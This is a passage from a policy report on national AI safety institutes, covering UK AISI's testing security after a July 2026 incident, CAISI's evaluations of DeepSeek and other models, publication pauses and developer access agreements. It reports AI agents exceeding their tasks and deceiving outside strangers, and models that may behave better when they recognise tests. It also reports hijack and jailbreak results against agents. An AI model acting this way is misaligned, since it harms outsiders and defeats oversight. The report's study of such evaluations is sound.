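- Tighter controls on internet access. Staff would have to justify giving a model access, and the network would limit what the model could do with it.
- Monitoring during the test. The July alarm came from general security monitoring, so the institute promised a system that could flag or block an agent's actions as they happened.
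- A review of how it designs evaluations. Designers should assume that a capable model might exceed its task, limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

By 1 October the institute had made all three changes and could resume "most evaluation activity", according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). "Most" implies that some tests remained on hold. The institute described this as the end of a first phase, with more security work to come. In August it had also announced a search of its past evaluations for similar behaviour and an independent review by METR. The two organisations were still discussing the review's scope.

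The incident also led to new research within two months. On 28 September AISI published a simulated test of whether models would make unsanctioned attacks on software projects, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI keeps testing and research in the same teams in the hope that unexpected results in routine tests will lead to new research questions and evaluations. That happened here, although AISI had not intended to make the discovery this way.

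### The cost of a more realistic test

A test without internet access would have been safer but probably would not have revealed how far an agent might go in deceiving strangers. AISI said the incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. However, the people who received the agents' messages had not agreed to take part, unlike participants in the institute's persuasion studies, who knew they were in a study.

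Simulation avoids this problem. In the September test, the institute could watch a model attack a software project without involving real volunteers. But a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently. Testing on the open internet does not fully solve this, since the agents in July may have believed that real people were part of the exercise.

An institute can also test models on a copy of its own systems. In a two-week project that AISI described in July 2026, its engineers asked several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a separate version of its research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. The setting was realistic and put no outsiders at risk, but such a project provides more evidence about how models can help defenders than about what an agent might do to outsiders.

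Making tests safer also takes people away from other work. Several AISI teams worked on the new security measures in the two months after the incident, with help from the NCSC. The measures will take staff time in future tests too. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, so the institute needs someone available at night to decide whether to stop the test if the monitoring system raises an alarm.

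## The United States: measurement science, model testing and the halt to public reports

The US centre is part of NIST, an agency that works mainly on measurement. NIST maintains the standards that let American factories and laboratories agree on a length or a voltage, and it has little power to order companies to do anything. It usually publishes its methods, because industry can't use a measurement that nobody else can repeat. Since 2024 the centre has also needed help from the agencies that know most about hacking and weapons, which usually keep their methods secret. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

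### What the centre took from its host agency

Much of the centre's research is about measurement itself, including the draft guide to benchmarks and the search for cheating in old tests. NIST also lists a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release and a guide to preparing for incidents while a developer trains or tests a model. Companies do not have to follow any of this guidance.

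The centre's tests of unreleased American models depend on agreements with their developers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he kept it as the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their systems or collaborate on research. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI products before the government adopts them.

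The centre turned to other parts of the government for knowledge of weapons and hacking. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute founded in November 2024 and chaired. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies.

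The members agreed to develop new tests together and to run joint assessments and red-teaming exercises. The small centre could then get a nuclear physicist's advice without hiring one. But the physicist's agency decides how much time to lend, and may have a say in what the centre can publish afterwards.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The White House had told the centre to study and publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

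NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the centre used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main results were:

- The best American model did better than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
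- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their work. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
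- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking result was probably the most useful to the public. Many benchmarks already measured ability, but a company choosing a model to read its email had few independent figures on how easily a stranger's message could hijack it. The announcement gives this result only as a ratio, so it doesn't show whether the American models failed often or almost never.

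The jailbreak result has a different limitation. The DeepSeek models are open, so a user can remove their safeguards altogether. The 94% figure therefore indicates how little effort misuse takes, but even an open model with better safeguards would not stop a determined criminal.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion is much broader than the tests allow, because the centre had tested three models from one company. A French or Canadian model might have done better. The announcement also said that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, but reported that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Readers had to separate a technical comparison from an advertisement for American products, and those who distrusted the advertisement had a reason to distrust the comparison. The announcement's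 flaws do not make the measurements wrong.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, later made a related complaint about proposals to restrict Chinese models. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he thought the restrictions would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Sacks was not criticising the centre's tests, but anyone who wants such restrictions can cite the results as evidence, which is a reason for the centre to word them carefully.

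### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The centre evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and described its method more fully than it had in the September announcement.

The testers ran V4 Pro on cloud servers they controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, to check that they had set the model up correctly. They then used nine benchmarks in five subjects that they had chosen before seeing any results. The table leaves out two mathematics benchmarks on which all three models scored at least 94%.

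| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
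| FrontierScience | Answer hard science questions | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, and much worse on hacking and abstract puzzles. On software tasks, it was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, which the centre built and kept private. One possible reason for the difference is that developers had trained their models on the public tasks or on something close to them. The two benchmarks also test different skills, so the difference doesn't prove that this happened.

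The centre combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It used the simple formula in NIST AI 800-3, which is based on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. The centre fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, gave the five subjects equal weight, and put the results on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

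V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

The centre concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Correcting that comparison was the evaluation's main contribution, because a developer can choose which tests it reports, and most customers lack both the time and the private benchmarks to check.

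The eight-month gap is an average over very different subjects, and it would have been shorter if the centre had given mathematics more weight and hacking less. The separate scores are more useful to a bank that wants a model to answer customers' questions, or to a ministry worried about cyberattacks. The gap may also depend on the token limits. On the hacking puzzles, the centre allowed one million tokens per attempt, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. The British institute has found that recent models need high limits to show their full hacking ability. A higher limit might have raised all the scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

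The centre found only one American model similar to DeepSeek's V4 Pro in quality and price. This was GPT-5.4 mini, whose ability score of 749 was close enough to V4 Pro's that the difference could have been due to chance. The centre compared their costs only on tasks that both had solved, so that a model wouldn't look cheaper on tasks it had failed. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. In September the centre had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. Both sides had new models by May, so the results don't contradict each other. Publishing both is some evidence that the centre's staff reported what they found whether or not it suited the Commerce Secretary.

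### The changes of April to July 2026

In April the administration removed Collin Burns as the centre's director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow. By the time the V4 Pro results came out, he had been replaced by Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and in the White House science office. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a Commerce official said Lutnick had also in April invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre.

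On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". In 2025 he had told officials to end his predecessor's rules on advanced AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded their developers' limits, and to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

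The order sets up a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack.
2. They set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models have reached it.
3. Developers that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
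4. The NSA's director decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers.

None of the three agencies in charge belongs to the Commerce Department, although the centre already tested models for hacking ability. The order is voluntary for developers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, so 30 days would comfortably be enough to run existing tests, while 90 might leave time to write new ones for a particular model.

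A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order had given a new group the job that the centre was already doing.

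Fall resigned in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

### What the centre went on publishing

NIST's list shows that after June the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and a notice about a third, GLM-5.3. It also published the guide to incidents and, on 24 November, the draft on measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces. The list includes no new assessment devoted to an American model, but the November report by the Associated Press on ABC News is too broad in saying that the centre has "stopped publishing its research".

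The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These gaps fit the British institute's estimate, published the same month, that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks.

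CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), complicates the impression from September that Chinese models are easy to hijack. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and picked the best for each situation, but never succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most requests that stated a criminal purpose. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, probably because none of those tasks stated a bad intention.

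This report also contains scores for American models, some with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack on the software behind the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. So the centre was still publishing hacking results for the model that had alarmed officials in June. Either the pause had exceptions or officials did not consider summary scores dangerous in a report about a Chinese rival. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, also compared Kimi K3 with American models.

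The centre also has a practical reason to publish reports on Chinese models. Anyone can download them, so it can test them without making an agreement with the developer, protecting company secrets or waiting for a launch. Testing an unreleased American model involves all three. This would explain a preference for Chinese models even without the AI Action Plan, but not the sudden halt in reports on how safely certain systems performed, which Congress began asking about in August, according to the Associated Press.

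Partners can still publish. In October, Scale AI published the DualChem results that FedScoop reported, so the public learned something about model risks from a private company that had no duty to disclose them.

### From the unpublished framework to the White House

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that the official gave no details, and that the White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day, so the companies that build the models were due to hear about it before the public did.

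In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check what the companies do. Trump issued his "Super Intelligence" order on 29 September. By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI overview page *Super intelligence* (2017), and the centre was renamed soon afterwards.

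Changes in who directs the centre may matter more than the renaming, which changed little by itself. In early October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of them, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also became the administration's AI coordinator. The Information then reported the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

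On 8 November, the Associated Press reported the centre's informal line to the White House, citing two anonymous former officials. Some critics fear the White House could change or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Other people think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president.

Both could be true. A centre with a budget of $10 million and no permanent head can easily lose an argument with a larger agency, and a White House office could help it win. But under an informal arrangement, there may be no record of who asked the centre to change a report or on what authority, as there should be under formal supervision. A scientist who objects to the change also has no obvious place to complain.

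### The case for keeping test results secret

A serious argument for the June instruction was that attackers can learn from published tests which model to use and which safeguards are weak. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, showed that a free model would help build a software attack without once refusing. A skilled attacker would have found this out in an afternoon, but the report may have saved a less skilled one some time.

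Intelligence agencies can also improve the tests. The NSA knows how foreign governments break into networks, so it can test whether a model could do the same, while outside researchers have to guess. Publishing such a test might reveal how much the agency knows about a foreign government's methods. Secret test questions, such as the AgentHarm tasks that the British institute withholds, also give fairer results.

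These reasons for secrecy are strong for working attacks, test questions and anything learned by spying, but much weaker for an overall score on a model that is already on sale. The centre had kept PortBench private while publishing the results, and the British institute published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after the launch without giving readers instructions for an attack.

### The case for publishing them

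Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA has expertise the country needs and wanted it to work with the centre. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, that the centre's staff had earned the trust of American developers, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

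Budd's argument is partly about competition with China. The centre appears to have had an exception for Chinese models since July, which would address much of that argument but would not help a hospital choosing between two American models. The V4 Pro evaluation was valuable because it corrected a developer's flattering choice of benchmarks, and American developers have the same reason to choose benchmarks that flatter their models.

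Secrecy also makes it harder for testers to find their own mistakes. The centre learned that it was running a coding benchmark differently from other evaluators only because those evaluators had posted their transcripts. A similar error in a classified evaluation could go unnoticed for years unless several agencies repeated the test, disagreed about the result and were willing to say so.

The agency has faced political pressure over its test results before, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. In 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks dismissed its director, Allen Astin, and complained that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" about AD-X2, an additive meant to make car batteries last longer. Time reported that the bureau had tested AD-X2 three times and found it worthless each time. Scientists protested, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave,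 according to NIST. Weeks reinstated Astin temporarily and let the National Academy of Sciences review the tests. The academy upheld the bureau's work without reservation that autumn, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). Astin stayed until 1969, according to the historian Joseph Martin. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a history of the agency, traces the trouble to the publication of test results in a form the general public could read. The Commerce Department had some control over publication even then, since the cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) reserves its public release to the department. Keeping the AD-X2 results secret might have spared Astin his dismissal, but buyers would have gone on paying for a useless product. The dispute ended because outside scientists could examine the tests, whereas few people could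 examine a classified evaluation of an AI model.

### Who checks a classified test

An outside check on the benchmarks doesn't have to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, accepts that the benchmarks of the June order will be classified, but objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, nobody outside the process has both the technical knowledge and the authority to catch the error. The threshold could be too high and let a dangerous model through without a review, or too low and delay harmless products.

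Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Many of their staff already have security clearance, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the laboratories already have the staff and secure buildings.

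Finding the time could be harder than Liu suggests, because the assessors would have to fit their work into a review of at most 30 days. They could save some time by checking the benchmark once, before any model arrives, instead of checking every result. This would also use scientists better, because a flaw in the benchmark affects more models than a mistake in a single test.

A second difficulty is that the laboratories would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays them for other work. NIST could appoint them instead, or choose some of the reviewers. Its staff have more experience than the NSA's in judging whether a benchmark measures what it should. Liu gives NIST the smaller task of publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The order currently contains none, so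 a power company that the government turns down can't tell what it would have to change.

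## Access to unreleased models and independence from developers

AISI and the US centre can test a closed model before its release only if the developer lets them. The developer also decides how much of the model they see, which limits the questions they can answer.

### What each kind of access allows

Anyone with an account can test a released model through the website or programming interface that customers use. A developer can also give an institute an early version, a version without safeguards, or internal details such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the signals inside it as it runs, and records of how the company trained it.

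| What the tester has | What the tester can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats users, and how easily an attacker gets past its safeguards | Whether a failed task shows a lack of ability or a working filter |
| Early version | What the model can do while the developer can still change it | How the finished product will behave, if the developer keeps training it |
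| Version without safeguards | How much harm the model could help with if its safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work |
| Internal details | Why the model behaves as it does | How people will use it |

A developer can give an institute an early version of a model with its safeguards off. Developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI has used such models in its cyber tests.

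Suppose a model completes 1 of 20 hacking tasks through the public interface. If a version without filters completes 15, the filters provide most of the protection, and an attacker who gets past them gains a capable assistant. If the unfiltered version completes only 2, the attacker gains little. A minister would want to know which is true, but testers can't find out through the public interface.

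The aftermath of the July 2026 incident in AISI's cyber tests shows why access to a model's internals matters. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Either would lead to good behaviour in a test, so a tester who sees only what a model writes and does will struggle to tell which explanation is right. A researcher with access to the model's internal signals could look for those that appear when it recognises a test, suppress them and see whether it behaves worse.

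Testers mostly need early access to a model, while researchers often need to look inside it. With that kind of access, researchers could study how models recognise tests using a two-year-old model. An agreement that offers only early use of a model through an interface therefore helps an institute's testing much more than its research.

### What the agreements cover

The US centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

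The agreements cover tests of models before and after release, as well as other research. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the centre can run tests in classified environments. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST also expects the agreements to help the government understand international competition in AI, a goal that has little to do with whether a model is safe.

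NIST did not say in its announcement who decides what the centre may publish. A developer has good reason to keep some findings private, such as those that reveal trade secrets or a flaw it hasn't fixed yet. But a right to remove secrets from a report might also let a developer remove an embarrassing score, and outsiders would have to read the agreements to know whether it does. However, the administration, not a developer, halted public reports in June 2026.

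AISI has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, is mainly about research and includes access to the company's models and data, as well as joint publications. This lets AISI's researchers work in some of the depth they need, but a company that co-writes a paper has more influence over its wording than one that is only its subject.

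A developer that refuses to share a model breaks no law in either country. The institute can still test the public version after launch, but the developer then has less chance to fix any problems. The institute cannot do even this if the developer releases the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

### How AISI lost early access for 17 days

The American government had cut off foreign users before. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. According to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was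 dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only approved American organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, which left open whether the institute would get the model. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

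On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly one of the officials who had told the US centre to pause its public reports.

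Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, collected the parties' accounts:

- A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.
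- A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.
- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The security argument makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because American agencies could use a head start to fix their own systems. But AISI might have found flaws that the Americans missed. Outsiders also couldn't judge how thorough the American review would be. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published its testing framework as of 10 September.

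On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). But AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least OpenAI was sharing models again.

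The 17 days are the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico's story appeared, and the reversal was reported 40 days after the model's launch.

The date of the White House's request is also unclear. Butcher writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, so it would have come by 1 September. The official's claim of a standing policy fits that timing. But AISI had early access to the first Mythos model in the spring and tested GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the policy already existed, American agencies must have finished reviewing those models first or made exceptions.

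### Whether dependence on goodwill softens the findings

An institute that needs a company's permission may be reluctant to embarrass it. The argument has four premises:

1. An institute can't test an unreleased closed model without the developer's permission.
2. The developer can withdraw that permission at little cost to itself.
3. A harsh public finding can drive away customers or encourage regulation, so it gives the developer a motive to withdraw.
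4. The institute's staff know this. Without anyone asking them to, they choose gentler words, delay publication or avoid awkward questions.

If all four are true, the institute will publish kinder findings than a tester with guaranteed access would.

The first premise is true in Britain and the United States. The second is legally true, but a company that shut AISI out after a bad report would look as if it had something to hide, and might prompt Parliament to legislate. Whether the third is true depends on the finding. A high hacking score may worry ministers but also impress customers, whereas no developer wants a report that its safeguards failed. The fourth is the hardest to check, because a report that staff have softened looks the same as a report on a model with few faults.

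AISI has published results unwelcome to developers. Its August 2026 incident report attributed most of the unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, but the agents had contacted outsiders who could have disclosed the incident themselves, so the report is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. AISI's critical findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on software projects are better evidence, because it published them on 28 September, four days after Politico's story, when its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt. Six weeks later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so OpenAI evidently did not punish it.

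Four weeks after the incident report, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and other foreign organisations. The timing could look like retaliation, but the company's statement about working with the US government suggests another reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside AISI's study on 23 October, so the two were still cooperating. AISI's staff might still be more cautious next time if they fear retaliation, which is all the fourth premise requires.

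Another reply is that developers benefit from outside tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and the developers didn't have to hire the specialists who found them. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep sharing models, but it gives little reason to expect frank publications, because a company can fix a flaw just as well after a private warning.

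Institutes can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission. The US centre could be blunt in its reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 because it did not depend on either developer for access. But open models lag several months behind closed ones, so an institute that tested only open models would learn about new dangers late.

Outsiders could also look for softening by comparing the wording of an institute's reports on open and closed models with similar test results. If the institute consistently described the same failure more gently in closed models, dependence on developers would be a likely explanation. This method would miss unpublished results, and AISI doesn't publish all its tests.

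AISI has therefore shown that it will sometimes publish findings a developer dislikes, but outsiders can't tell how often it holds back. The September episode also showed that AISI needs the goodwill of the White House as well as the companies, so it has a reason to avoid offending either. The four premises leave out this dependence on the White House.

### A legal right of access

British ministers have changed their emphasis on legislation several times. In March 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark, asked about regulatory powers for the institute, said the government aimed to legislate on the most powerful AI systems, according to Hansard. In July, asked about statutory powers, she said most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the House of Lords a similar answer in October,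 Parallel Parliament reports. Under this approach, a health regulator might check how a hospital uses an AI system, but such checks can't give anyone access to an unreleased model, because no hospital is using it yet.

In a December 2025 debate, an MP called for a stronger statutory remit for AISI and regretted that the government would not introduce an AI bill that session (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The loss of access the following autumn strengthened the case for a law, and in November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended powers to see models and stop their release.

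A useful law would have to specify which models it covers, how early testers get them, and whether testers also get a version without safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could comply by giving AISI access to only the public interface the evening before launch.

The main drawback of a law requiring developers to let AISI test models before release is that British customers might get new models late or not at all. The leading developers are American, and Britain's best means of enforcing the law would be to keep a model off the British market until AISI had tested it. A company might accept that delay rather than submit to testing. The European Union, which already has legal powers over developers, has more leverage because its market is larger.

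A British law might not have prevented the September episode either. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between obeying it and following a request from their own government, unless they avoided the conflict by launching only in the United States. Such a law would be more useful against a developer that refused access for its own reasons.

### Independent assessors

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the United States would have non-profit laboratories check the government's classified tests. Britain could also appoint outside assessors to repeat some of AISI's tests and publish their own conclusions, which might expose any finding AISI had softened.

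The main drawback is time, because a second team would need access to the same model in the few weeks before launch. It would probably also compete with AISI for the same specialists. The assessors would still depend on someone for money and access, and a private firm that a developer chose and paid would have more reason than AISI to please that developer.

A less demanding arrangement would give the assessors AISI's full test results but not the model. They could compare the results with the published report and say whether the report omitted anything important. This would directly address the worry about softened findings, and they could do most of the work after the launch. The arrangement would not help AISI obtain a model that a developer or the White House wanted to withhold.

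### Research that needs no early access

AISI could also put more of its staff on work that doesn't require unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend this partly because AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Much of AISI's research, such as its work on alignment proofs and persuasion, already doesn't require access to those models.

This is the only one of the three remedies that the British government could adopt without the cooperation of companies or the US government. It would also make AISI's staff freer to criticise developers, because they would have less to lose. The main drawback is that warnings would come later, since if AISI first saw a model on launch day, it would learn what the model could do at the same time as any attacker with an account.

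## Research spread across universities and laboratories: Canada, France, India, Singapore and China

Universities can do much AI safety research without access to unreleased models, and several governments leave most of this research to existing universities and laboratories. A small central office distributes funding, advises ministers and deals with other countries, while the researchers keep their employers, colleagues and equipment.

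Spreading research across universities and laboratories suits a country that can't match AISI's salaries. A professor who would never join a ministry may accept a grant to study deepfakes, and the government doesn't have to build a laboratory first. But the government office doesn't employ the researchers it relies on, so it can't tell them to drop their work when a company announces a worrying model.

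AISI's teams do both research and testing. In a network, the two jobs often go to different organisations, as in Canada, Singapore and India. France and China have looser arrangements.

| Country | Coordinating body | Who does the research | Who chooses the research | Who tests AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | An office in the innovation ministry | Universities and the National Research Council | Academics in one stream, the government in the other | The government stream, partly with foreign institutes |
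| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre, at a university | The centre and other Singaporean researchers | The centre, within four broad areas | Mainly companies and private testing firms, with some government tools |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Universities, start-ups and other partners | The government sets themes and a committee helps to pick projects | Project teams, which mostly build tools for others to use |

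### Canada: one stream for academics and one for the government

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 inside the innovation ministry. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament, describes two streams of research:

- In the investigator-led stream, researchers propose their own projects. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds scientists at many universities, runs this stream under an agreement with the government.
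- In the government-directed stream, the National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, works with Canadian and foreign partners on the government's priorities. This stream had started 13 projects by late 2025.

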